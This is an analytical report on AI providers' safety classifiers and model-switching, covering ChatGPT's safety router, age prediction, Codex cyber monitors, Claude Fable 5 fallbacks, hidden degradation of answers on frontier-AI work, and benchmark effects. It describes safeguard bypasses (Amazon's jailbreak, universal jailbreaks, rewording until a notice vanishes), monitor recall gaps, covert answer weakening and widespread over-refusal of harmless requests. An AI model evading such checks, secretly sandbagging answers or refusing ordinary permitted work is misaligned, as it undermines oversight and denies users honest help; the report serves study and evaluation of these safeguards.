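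| Claude Fable 5 safeguards | Requests in restricted areas such as hacking and biology | A Claude Opus model answers | In the apps, the rest of the conversation |

### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

On September 28, 2025, Willison (2025) reproduced a statement that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had made in response to strong reactions from GPT-4o users. Turley said OpenAI was testing a safety router. When a message touched on a sensitive or emotional topic, the router could switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations. It chose separately for each message. ChatGPT did not notify users of the switch but would name the active model if asked.

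Suppose someone using GPT-4o writes that their dog has died and asks for a few words to read at the burial. The router labels the message emotional and sends it to the more cautious model. The user then asks for a shorter version, and GPT-4o answers. The label affects only one answer, but the user sees the tone change during the conversation without knowing why.

OpenAI's reason for switching models was that some handle sensitive conversations better than others. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians compared an updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o. The updated model gave 52% fewer undesired answers in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and 39% fewer in those about mental health. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

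This is good evidence for moving people at risk away from GPT-4o, but weaker evidence for the switch as it worked in September. On an automated test of difficult mental health conversations, 92% of the updated model's answers met OpenAI's standards, compared with 27% for the previous GPT-5. Before the update, a correctly classified request could therefore still have received a poor answer, unless the router was already using a better version.

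The tests also left out harmless messages like the one about the dog. The Decoder describes a user's tests in which ChatGPT often sent harmless emotional or personal messages, and questions about its own persona, to a stricter model. Users found this patronising and objected that OpenAI did not tell them when or why it happened. OpenAI had first presented the idea as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress", a much narrower label than "sensitive and emotional topics".

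OpenAI acknowledged in October that a system has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of dangerous conversations. It estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With the 700 million weekly users ChatGPT had in August 2025, that would be about a million people. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because one person can send hundreds of messages and the definition for messages is broader. Neither measures how often the router switched models or how often those switches were mistakes.

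A router that assesses messages one at a time can also miss risk that builds up slowly. A question about how much of a common painkiller is safe to take reads differently if the user wrote the day before about wanting to die. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes two changes. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to make better use of what the user said earlier in a conversation. It also added safety summaries, short notes that a separate model writes about serious warning signs in earlier conversations. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

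In OpenAI's tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests that spanned several conversations, the improvements on GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. The summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters more for the summaries than for a label that lasts one message, because a mistake in a summary can affect the user's later conversations.

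### Age prediction in ChatGPT

Some people complained that the safety router blurred the line between protecting children and restricting everyone. Age prediction handles the decision about children separately, by labeling accounts. OpenAI began rolling it out on January 20, 2026, and planned to extend it to the EU some weeks later. On accounts labeled as under 18, ChatGPT reduces graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, sexual or violent role play, risky viral challenges and content that promotes extreme dieting. OpenAI also shows no ads on these accounts.

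An adult mislabeled as a teenager loses some legitimate uses, such as help with a violent scene in a novel. To regain them, the adult must give a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the system mislabeled some adults and that users saw the verification as an invasion of privacy. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the images within seven days and that OpenAI never receives them.

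A teenager whom the system labels as an adult gets the ordinary version of ChatGPT and has little reason to report the mistake, so complaints mostly reveal the opposite error, adults labeled as teenagers. But OpenAI keeps running age prediction on the teenager's account, so it may still correct the label based on later signals.

OpenAI's descriptions of age prediction contain no error rates. Sherwood News, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. This probably means that it misclassified 12% of minors, not that 12% of all its predictions were wrong. The report doesn't say how often it classified adults as minors, and there are probably far more adult users. If the system misclassified 2% of adults, it would put two million people in the teenage version for every 100 million adult users.

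The 12% figure attracted attention because OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The mode would have made mistaking a minor for an adult a more serious error, even with the same classifier. OpenAI's council of mental health advisers unanimously opposed the plan, partly for reasons unrelated to age prediction, such as the risk of emotional dependence. OpenAI delayed the feature, saying it wanted to focus on other products.

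### Suspected hacking in Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026, was the first model the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The same skills help people attack software and defend it, so OpenAI wanted to restrict some uses without blocking ordinary security work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picks out cybersecurity content, and a reasoning model then judges whether it is harmful, risky but possibly legitimate, or low-risk. OpenAI uses the results to send some high-risk traffic to a less capable model and to identify accounts that need investigation.

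OpenAI tested the second stage on deliberately difficult cases, including borderline requests and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. It published the monitor's recall, which is the share of dangerous content it caught, and its precision, which is the share of its flags that were correct. For users' prompts, recall was 77.8% and precision was 37.1%. For the model's responses, recall was 88.8% and precision was 24.1%. The table converts these percentages into counts for every 100 dangerous items in the test.

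| | Caught | Missed | Other items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 78 | 22 | 132 |
| Responses | 89 | 11 | 280 |

OpenAI says it chose to catch as much dangerous activity as possible, even if that sometimes blocked low-risk work. Neither set of figures applies to ordinary traffic, where most requests are easier to judge but dangerous ones are much rarer. The first stage can also miss dangerous requests, and OpenAI set a minimum recall of 90% for it.

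Expert testers also spent 2,151 hours searching for dangerous content that the second stage failed to block, and found 132 confirmed examples. In another 1,375 hours, testers found six universal jailbreaks, each of which worked on all six requests OpenAI had supplied. The UK government's AI Security Institute developed its own universal jailbreak in about ten hours. OpenAI described the monitor as one layer among several and said it would fix the gaps.

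The label applied to the whole account, so a developer who had tested a company's defences one day could get GPT-5.2 the next day while working on a shopping page. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that affected users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining a verification programme. OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases, which would limit the effect of each error.

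Most users couldn't see the rerouting when it began, because only a test version of Codex's command-line program displayed a notice. OpenAI promised notices elsewhere within days. On February 12, a paying user noticed that Codex had become slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logging and posted the result on the forum Hacker News as *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). The log entry for a completed response listed the model as gpt-5.2-2025-12-11. This is much better evidence of which model answered than an impression of speed or style, because the record came from OpenAI's server, but it doesn't show why that model was used. The same user later wrote that the problem had returned even after identity verification.

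Some of the flags that month came from a bug that wrongly marked users for cyber abuse. OpenAI appears to have fixed it. Users could not tell this fault from an ordinary false positive, since both produced the same switch. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user complained that false triggers were locking people out of a model they had been using.

According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, developers who reach its cybersecurity models through its programming interface now get an error message or temporarily lose access when OpenAI flags activity as suspicious, so they know that something has happened. If an organisation doesn't give OpenAI a separate identifier for each of its users, suspicious activity by one user can now lead OpenAI to suspend the whole organisation. An organisation that thinks this is a mistake can appeal before the seven-day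 suspension ends.

### Fallback at the launch of Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using Claude's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 was far better than a refusal. This fallback made broad classifiers easier to justify, because users whose requests were wrongly flagged usually still got an answer, though a somewhat worse one.

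In Anthropic's programming interface, a refused request falls back to another model only if the developer sets this up. Otherwise, the program receives a reason for the refusal instead of an answer. The response still carries code 200, which normally means success on the web, so a program that checks only for error codes could miss the refusal.

Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This is easy to confuse with a share of requests. Suppose that people hold 1,000 sessions of 20 requests each, and that in 50 of those sessions the classifier flags the eleventh request. Then:

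- 5% of sessions include a fallback;
- 0.25% of requests trigger one;
- 2.5% of requests get their answer from Opus, if the switch lasts for the rest of the session;
- about 40% of projects include a fallback, if each project takes ten sessions and the flags are independent.

All four figures describe the same classifier, but giving 5% as the share of flagged requests would overstate that share twentyfold. The 5% also includes correct flags, so it isn't an error rate. It is an average across users whose rates differed widely, because Fable fell back on most biology and chemistry requests at launch. A biologist might have seen a notice in nearly every session, while a tax adviser might almost never have seen one.

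### Hidden limits on AI development

Anthropic also restricted a fourth subject, the development of frontier language models, and at first hid these restrictions from users. The restricted work included building systems that prepare training data, spreading training over many machines and designing specialised chips. Fable would still answer such requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful. The system card listed three possible methods: rewriting the prompt, using steering vectors (which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction) and adding a small set of extra trained weights. Anthropic has since removed the passage on these restrictions from the card, but Willison (2026) and Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quote it.

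Two press accounts described the hidden limits incorrectly. WinBuzzer (2026) called them a safeguard against distillation, although requests flagged by the distillation classifier were already openly sent to a fallback model. Fable 5 itself would have answered the limited requests, although Fortune (2026) wrote that Fable would silently default to a less capable model. The limits would therefore not have been visible even in a log that recorded the model's name, like the Codex user's.

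Anthropic was concerned that Fable could help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally strong safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that the classifier would stop those most willing to break the rules. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). WinBuzzer reports that visible safeguards may be easier to probe and may produce more false positives while the classifiers improve. A visible notice tells users when the classifier has flagged a request, so someone trying to evade the classifier can keep rewording the request until the notice disappears. To resist this, the classifier probably has to flag a wider range of requests, which affects more innocent users.

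Critics of the hidden limits argued that a tool should either do what the user asks or admit that it won't. Researchers also objected that hidden limits could distort tests of the model. Such limits are especially damaging when the classifier mislabels a request. For example, a university researcher might ask Fable to speed up a small training experiment, which the classifier mistakes for frontier development. The researcher would get a plausible but poor plan, try it and conclude that the idea doesn't work. Seeing no error, the researcher wouldn't report one, and Anthropic would lose a chance to learn that its classifier was wrong.

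At 0.03%, only 300 of every million requests would have received a weakened answer. But people doing technical AI work could not tell whether their requests were among them, so the uncertainty affected many more people than the limits did. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argued more broadly that users need guarantees about both how a model is trained and how it is run, because a company can train a model to behave in a certain way and then change that behaviour while the model is running.

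Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself rather than its secrecy. He wrote that if Anthropic wanted to slow AI development, it should stop using its own leading model to work on frontier AI and let everyone else have access. A visible notice does not address this objection. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction but made a serious mistake by hiding it.

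Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible within two days of the launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the change on June 11, after which flagged requests about frontier development fell back openly to Opus. In September, Anthropic listed frontier development among the categories with its lowest false positive rates, which suggests that visible limits did not make the classifier unusually inaccurate. But it did not publish the rates, so outsiders can't tell how low they are or whether they rose when the limits became visible.

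### The safety margin and Amazon's report

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and gotten it to identify several software vulnerabilities. Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The order barred access by foreign nationals, and Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

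Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor failure, because the request fell near the edge of what the classifier was supposed to block. The company had deliberately set the classifier to flag some requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100. Clearly harmful requests score above 70, and ambiguous ones, which could help either an attacker or a defender, score between 40 and 70. The company wants to block both groups. A threshold of 40 would do that, but the company sets it at 20 to leave a margin. The classifier therefore also blocks requests that score between 20 and 40, such as fixing a fault in a login page, which are probably harmless.

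If someone finds a wording that lowers a request's score by 25 points, an ambiguous request that would have scored 50 now scores 25. A threshold of 40 would let it through, but the lower threshold still blocks it. The login request drops from 35 to 10 and gets through. That counts as a jailbreak, since the classifier should have blocked the request, but the user has gained nothing dangerous. The margin therefore allows for deliberate tricks as well as the classifier's own mistakes, but everyone whose ordinary request scores within the margin gets a weaker model.

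Anthropic supported its account with tests in which Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. This is strong evidence that the technique gave attackers little they couldn't already get. It is less clear that the request belonged in the margin, because Anthropic also gives finding vulnerabilities as an example of an ambiguous request, a category one step closer to harm than the margin.

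Anthropic nevertheless retrained the classifier, which now blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That rate applies only to this technique, not to misuse in general. The company also said that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure.

### The August update for biology

On August 6, Anthropic began replacing the broad launch classifier for biology with a narrower one, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Requests that the narrower classifier still flagged went to the newer Opus 5.

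The 85% is the drop in all biology fallbacks, correct and mistaken, so it does not measure the reduction in errors. Suppose 10 of every 100 fallbacks under the old classifier concerned dual-use research, which Anthropic still wanted to restrict, and the other 90 were harmless. The table shows two ways the total could have fallen from 100 to 15.

| | Dual-use requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Total |
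|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| New classifier, no new misses | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| New classifier, three new misses | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still generally flag harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish a miss rate. The update probably helped most users, since the old classifier had flagged questions about ordinary lab results. But an operator can reduce fallbacks just by flagging less, so the 85% reduction alone doesn't show that the classifier became better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones.

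### The rules for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5

By December 2026, Anthropic was applying similar checks to Fable 5.2 and to Opus 5.5, the model it recommends for most work. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* and its counterpart for the Fable models, flagged requests about offensive hacking go to Opus 4.8, while those about dual-use biology or frontier model development go to Opus 5. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 block attempts to extract their private reasoning without passing the request to another model.

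Which requests are restricted depends on how capable the model is. Opus 5 answers biology questions without falling back, because Anthropic judges it less able than Fable 5 to do long research projects. Opus 5.5 is more capable in biology than Opus 5, so it has safeguards similar to Fable's. In cybersecurity, Opus 5.5 can scan source code for vulnerabilities, while Anthropic tells Fable users to expect frequent fallbacks even on routine security tasks. A security engineer may therefore get more help from Opus 5.5 than from Fable, the nominally stronger model.

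The checks cover files, search results, saved memories and material from connected services. In the apps, a switch lasts for the rest of the conversation, so one flagged file can affect many answers. For example, someone might ask Fable 5.2 to summarise 50 documents, one of which analyses a computer virus. If the classifier flags that document, Opus 4.8 writes the summary and answers later questions about the other 49, unless the user notices and switches back.

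Fallback can also fail, because the Opus models have their own safety checks and may block the same request again. When a classifier for biology, distillation or frontier development blocks a request before any answer appears, Anthropic still charges for it, even if the block was a false positive, to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Anthropic says it doesn't charge for blocks at that stage in other categories because these three have the lowest false positive rates, which implies that the rate for cybersecurity is higher.

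### Weighing false flags against missed misuse

The main argument for accepting many false positives is that a single miss could be extremely costly. If each unnecessary fallback costs a user 10 cents in time and quality, a lower threshold that causes a million more of them costs $100,000. If a serious cyberattack would cause $10 million of damage, the lower threshold is worthwhile if it reduces the expected number of such attacks by more than 0.01. A biological attack could cause vastly more damage, so an even smaller reduction would justify the same number of fallbacks. Anthropic also says that broad classifiers let it release Fable weeks or months earlier than if it had waited for precise ones.

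This calculation treats a million small inconveniences to different people as interchangeable, but false positives fall mostly on particular groups. The questions that look most like an attacker's often come from people who protect software or study disease, and repeated fallbacks can make the model useless for their work. Both companies offer verification programmes for this reason.

False positives can also make a system less safe. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that false positives add to its reviewers' work and can delay the discovery of malicious users. This problem is greatest where a flag leads to an investigation, so more false flags are acceptable from a classifier that only switches the model than from one whose results people have to check.

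The companies publish too little to show whether they have found the right balance between missed cases and false alarms. OpenAI's figures for the GPT-5.3-Codex monitor are the most complete, because they include both recall and precision on the same test. They imply that the monitor missed 22.2% of dangerous prompts and 11.2% of dangerous responses, although the test included only hard cases. OpenAI has published no such figures for age prediction, and its posts on sensitive conversations don't give the safety router's miss rate.

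For Fable, Anthropic published a miss rate of under 1% for the technique in Amazon's report, but no overall miss rate for the classifiers. It also reported that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. OpenAI's testers found six in 1,375 hours, but they were attacking a single component on earlier versions of its model, and the two companies used different tasks, so the comparison doesn't prove that Anthropic's safeguards are stronger. Hours of testing measure how hard a safeguard is to defeat, but not what share of harmful requests gets through in ordinary use.

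## Outside measurements and user reports of switched models

Much of the other evidence about switched models comes from customers, testing companies and people who read their own logs. They have to find out which model wrote an answer before they can measure anything.

### How outsiders detect a switch

An on-screen notice is the easiest sign to spot, but it appears only where the company puts one. Fable 5's first users saw notices for hacking and biology, but the limits on AI development were hidden until Anthropic made them visible too. The model name in an app can also mislead if it only shows which model the user selected. In *Complaints about secretly switching models*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a ChatGPT user objected that the app still displayed "GPT-4o" after a switch to GPT-5. The post doesn't explain how the user knew about the switch.

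According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Claude Code recorded each switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event, not in the answer. An evaluator who saved only the answers could not tell which model had written them.

Developers can read the model's name in the data returned with each answer, but switches are easy to miscount. If Fable refuses a request and the developer hasn't set up a fallback, Anthropic's response still lists Fable as the model, although it contains no answer. Inspect, a testing program from the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore records both the model requested and the model that answered, and marks the point in the conversation where the model changed. The institute's *Fallbacks* explains that when another model answers, Anthropic's interface doesn't report which category of classifier caused the switch. Evaluators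 can count these switches but can't sort them into hacking and biology.

Differences in speed and style are weaker evidence of a switch, since a busy server can slow an answer and an update can change a model's tone. Speed is more useful for working out what blocked a request. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, found that most of Fable 5.1's refusals on biosecurity tasks came almost instantly, which suggests that a classifier blocked those requests before the model began to answer.

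An auditor without logs could statistically compare the service's answers with those from a genuine copy of the expected model. Suppose the expected model begins its answer to a question with "Yes" 60% of the time and a suspected replacement does so 50% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a complete substitution, the auditor would need about 400 answers from each source. If the service switches only 8% of requests, its rate drops from 60% to 59.2%, and the auditor would need about 60,000 answers from each. Choosing questions that are likely to trigger a switch would greatly reduce these numbers. Getting a genuine copy is harder, because outsiders can often reach a commercial model only through the service they want to audit.

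Repeating a benchmark can show that a model's performance has changed, even without a genuine copy for comparison, but it can't show why. Mercor, which tests models on professional work, compared Fable 5's scores at its launch with those after its return in July. The score fell from 61.3% to 59.3% on software tasks that involved connecting systems, and from 69.7% to 50.3% on tasks that involved diagnosing faults from monitoring data. Scores for office work hardly changed. Anthropic had warned that its retrained cybersecurity classifier would flag more harmless debugging requests, so extra fallbacks are a likely explanation for the declines.

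### What the June 2026 scores measured

When Fable 5 refused a request, evaluators testing it at launch had to decide whether to let Opus 4.8 answer, count the refusal as a failure, or leave the task out.

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 on its Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks, and let Opus 4.8 answer when requests were switched to it. Fable 5 came first with a score of 64.9. Opus answered in about 8% of the tasks, mostly scientific questions. The share was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test across many subjects, but only 2% on a benchmark of ordinary professional work.

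These blended scores are a reasonable guide for a customer who uses the same fallback. They may also be close to what Fable would have scored alone. Fable got 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a little over 7 points more than Opus 4.8. If the switch lowered accuracy by 7 points on the 9% of questions that triggered it, the blended score was about 0.6 points lower than Fable would have scored alone.

Vals AI, another testing company, also used Opus 4.8 as a fallback. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives the reason as a high rate of refusals, especially on biology and cybersecurity questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* compares those results with a second set, in which every refusal counted as a failure:

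| Test | Opus 4.8 answers refused questions | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

On GPQA Diamond, Fable ranked second with the fallback to Opus and 94th without it. The 37.6-point difference comes from questions that Fable refused and Opus answered correctly, so the safeguards must have blocked at least that share of the test. Neither score measures how good Fable is at science, because Fable didn't answer the blocked questions.

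Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, compared Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 only on the 917 tasks that both completed, and Fable scored less than one point higher. Tessl acknowledges that Fable refused another 26 tasks that Opus finished. Those are about 3% of the combined total, so counting them as failures would probably have put Fable behind.

The ARC Prize Foundation published no verified score for Fable 5 because it declined to submit its private reasoning puzzles under Anthropic's data retention rule. The rule required users of the model to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days.

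### How a small average hides a heavy loss

Counting refusals as failures lowers the Vals Index by only 0.22 points, but it lowers the GPQA Diamond score by 37.6. Since this way of scoring can't raise any score, GPQA Diamond, a science test, can make up at most 0.22 / 37.62, or about 0.6%, of the index, and it probably isn't included at all. A laboratory that chose a model by its overall score would have had no warning of the drop on science questions.

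A small test by an unnamed user, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, shows the same unevenness between subjects. The user sent 120 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU to Fable 5, each in a separate Claude Code session. As a control, the user sent the same questions to Opus 4.8, which answered all of them.

| Subject | Questions blocked on Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
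| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Overall, 36% of the questions were blocked, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but that figure depends on the choice of subjects. At the rates for each subject, a school that sent 98 mathematics questions and two biology questions would have only the two biology questions blocked, or 2% of its requests.

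The control rules out the questions and the test program as causes of the blocks. But 15 questions per subject are too few to establish the author's conclusion that the classifier was stricter on school biology than on virology. If it were equally strict on both, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The biology rates are also out of date because Anthropic introduced a narrower classifier in August.

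The result for computer security seems to contradict that of Vals AI, which saw refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The results probably differ because the MMLU questions test textbook knowledge, whereas other security tests require a model to break into something. Endor Labs, a software security company, had Fable 5 write safe code in 200 security-related tasks and saw no refusals.

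Rates can also differ because evaluators count different things. In June, Artificial Analysis reported that about 8% of tasks were switched. In September, it counted tokens instead, and reported that fallback models had produced about 4% of Fable 5.1's output on its index. The same rate of switching could produce both figures if answers to switched tasks were half as long as the others.

### Comparing untouched and diverted tasks

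For *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), Sun, Han and colleagues collected long tasks, such as producing machining instructions or a financial workbook, from professionals in 55 fields. Claude Code fully completed 22.0% of the 152 public tasks with Fable 5 and 15.8% with Opus 4.8. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 fully completed 24.0%.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a completion rate of 22.8% on untouched tasks, which Fable did alone, and 17.6% on diverted tasks, where Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work. The gap of about 5 percentage points doesn't measure the effect of the switch, because the tasks were not randomly assigned. The classifier diverted tasks based on their content, and many of those were scientific. The switch did no harm if Fable alone would have completed only 17.6% of the diverted tasks, but it lowered the rate by about 12 points if Fable would have completed 30%.

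GPT-5.5 provides a partial check, since Anthropic's classifiers didn't affect it. It completed 23.8% of the tasks that weren't diverted and 24.0% of all tasks, so it must have done about equally well on the diverted ones. This suggests the diverted tasks weren't harder in general, which makes it more likely that the switch lowered Fable's result. But the groups are small enough that a 5-point gap could easily be due to chance.

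The published figures also appear to disagree about how many tasks were diverted. If all three of Fable's pass rates come from the same runs, the diverted share is

(22.8 − 22.0) / (22.8 − 17.6) ≈ 15%,

but the evaluators reported that Fable refused about 35% of tasks. The most likely explanation is that the three rates come from different runs. On 152 tasks, 22.0% is 33.5 tasks, and the half means that the overall figure must average repeated runs of at least some tasks. The other two rates fit a single run, since 23 of 101 is 22.8% and 9 of 51 is 17.6%. No other way of dividing 152 tasks produces both percentages. The diverted share would then be 51 of 152, or 34%, in line with the reported 35%.

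That single run would have an overall pass rate of 21.1%. The two groups' rates are so close together that a difference of less than one percentage point in the overall rate changes the estimated share from 34% to 15%.

Running the same tasks with and without the classifiers avoids the problem of unlike groups. Anthropic did this on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. R&D World (2026) gives the scores as 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5. According to Digital Applied (2026), which cites Anthropic's system card, 20.9% of Fable's attempts switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. If the safeguards made no difference to the other attempts, the loss in the affected ones was

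3.7 / 0.209 ≈ 18 percentage points.

Opus 4.8 on its own scored 82.7%, only 5.3 points below Mythos 5, so the switch lowered the score by more than the usual gap between the models. Opus may have performed worse when taking over unfinished work, or the classifier may have flagged the tasks on which Mythos 5 had the largest advantage.

In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), 23 of 267 tasks on the same benchmark used a fallback. Counting those as failures lowered the score from 85.0% to 79.0%, so 16 of the 23 (70%) succeeded, compared with 86% of the rest. Vals AI had no version of Fable 5.1 without the classifiers to try on the 23 tasks, so it is unclear how much of that gap came from the switch.

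### A switch triggered by "hello"

Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, filed issue 66657 in Claude Code's public bug tracker on June 9, 2026, the day Fable 5 came out. He reported that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 at the first message of nearly every session on his account, before Claude had read any files or used any tools. In one of those sessions, he had typed only "hello!". Claburn (2026) quotes the report in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, an article for The Register.

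Famulare called the switch silent, although Anthropic had said that users would get a notice. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, he saw the problem in six sessions in a row. He concluded that the classifier was reacting to text that Claude Code sends with every request. That text includes the program's standing instructions and descriptions of the tools Claude can use, and it can be much longer than the user's message.

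His conclusion is plausible, because a greeting alone contains nothing for a safety classifier to flag. But the standard text that every Claude Code user sends can't be the whole cause. The exam-question test also ran through Claude Code, and none of its 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics triggered a block. Something specific to Famulare's setup, such as the tools he had connected, probably contributed. He or Anthropic could have identified it by sending the same greeting repeatedly and removing one tool description at a time.

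Users have difficulty avoiding this kind of error. Someone whose question triggers a flag can reword it, but Famulare could not see or edit most of the text sent with his greeting. The same text is sent with every new session, so the error rate for one person can be close to 100%. If one account in 1,000 had this problem, the errors would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the average rate across all accounts.

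LatchBio's tests of Fable 5.1 also suggest that the surrounding software affects how often a model refuses. On SpatialBench-Verified, one of LatchBio's biology benchmarks, the model refused 16.8% of the time in Claude Code and 49.3% in Pi, another agent program. Opus 5 refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi on every benchmark outside biosecurity. The two programs send different standing text, but they also lead a model to take different steps and read different files, so the text alone may not explain the gap.

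Claburn lists other complaints from the first two days. One user couldn't get help editing the résumé of a security architect, and the immunologist Derya Unutmaz wrote that Fable flagged the word "cancer". Claburn puts the number of Claude users at 18 to 30 million, so a fault affecting one user in 10,000 would give 1,800 to 3,000 people reason to complain. Many bug reports are therefore compatible with a low error rate. Anthropic told The Register that it had made the safeguards too strict.

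### One user's tests of ChatGPT's safety router

The Decoder described tests of ChatGPT's safety router by a user who goes by the name Lex. In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, Lex (2025) examined 48 exchanges with ChatGPT. Technical data sent with the answers included the name of the model that produced them. For some messages, the model was gpt-5-chat-safety, which Lex had not selected and OpenAI had not documented. The model name is strong evidence that the switches took place.

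The most informative part is a pair of similar requests. "Distil that last reply for me" went to the ordinary GPT-5. "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model. Lex had named ChatGPT's persona Nexus. Both requests were for a summary and neither showed distress, so the friendly wording probably caused the switch.

But the second message adds both praise and a name, and the two messages came at different points in a conversation. The router may have reacted to the praise, the name, the combination or something said earlier. To separate these causes, a tester would send four versions of the request (with both the praise and the name, with only the praise, with only the name, and with neither), each many times and always in a new conversation. Lex concluded that any emotional or personal message triggers the router, but one pair of messages and a few dozen exchanges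 from a single user can't establish that.

Lex's examples also can't give an error rate, because Lex selected only exchanges that had gone to the safety model, then used a language model, DeepSeek V3.1, to sort them by the user's intent. They can show what kinds of harmless message the router sometimes diverts, but a false positive rate also requires the harmless messages that it left alone. Thirty diverted harmless messages would be a rate of 30% for a user who had sent 100 such messages, but 1% for one who had sent 3,000. Lex was also deliberately testing the router with affectionate messages and questions about the persona, so even a complete count would not give the rate for ordinary users. The 48 exchanges also can't show how often the router missed someone in real distress.

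## Tests of designs that let a later stage change the label

A wrong label does less harm if a later stage can change it. To improve on the first classifier, that stage usually needs information the classifier lacked, such as the model's answer or proof of the user's identity. Six designs differ in what information the later stage uses and which mistakes it can reverse.

| Later stage | New information | Mistakes it can reverse |
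|---|---|---|
| Second classifier for flagged requests | A slower, more careful reading | False positives |
| Check on the answer | What the model actually writes | False negatives |
| Strong model after a cheap attempt | The cheap model's answer | Hard requests labeled easy |
| Answering model's own judgment | The whole request and the possible answers | Both kinds, by degrees |
| Agent that hands back or asks | A mismatch with its tools, or the user's reply | Wrong intents |
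| Person who overrides the label | Who is asking, and why | Mostly false positives |

### A second classifier for flagged requests

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a two-stage check for cybersecurity. The first stage screens all traffic with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activity while the model processes text. When the probe flags an exchange, a separate language model reads it, and the two verdicts together determine whether the exchange is blocked.

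The system card's text gives no error rates for the two stages, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on the same design, does. The researchers tested the design on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their probe multiplies numbers the model has already computed by learned weights and sums the results. They estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate language model.

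For a flagged exchange, the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

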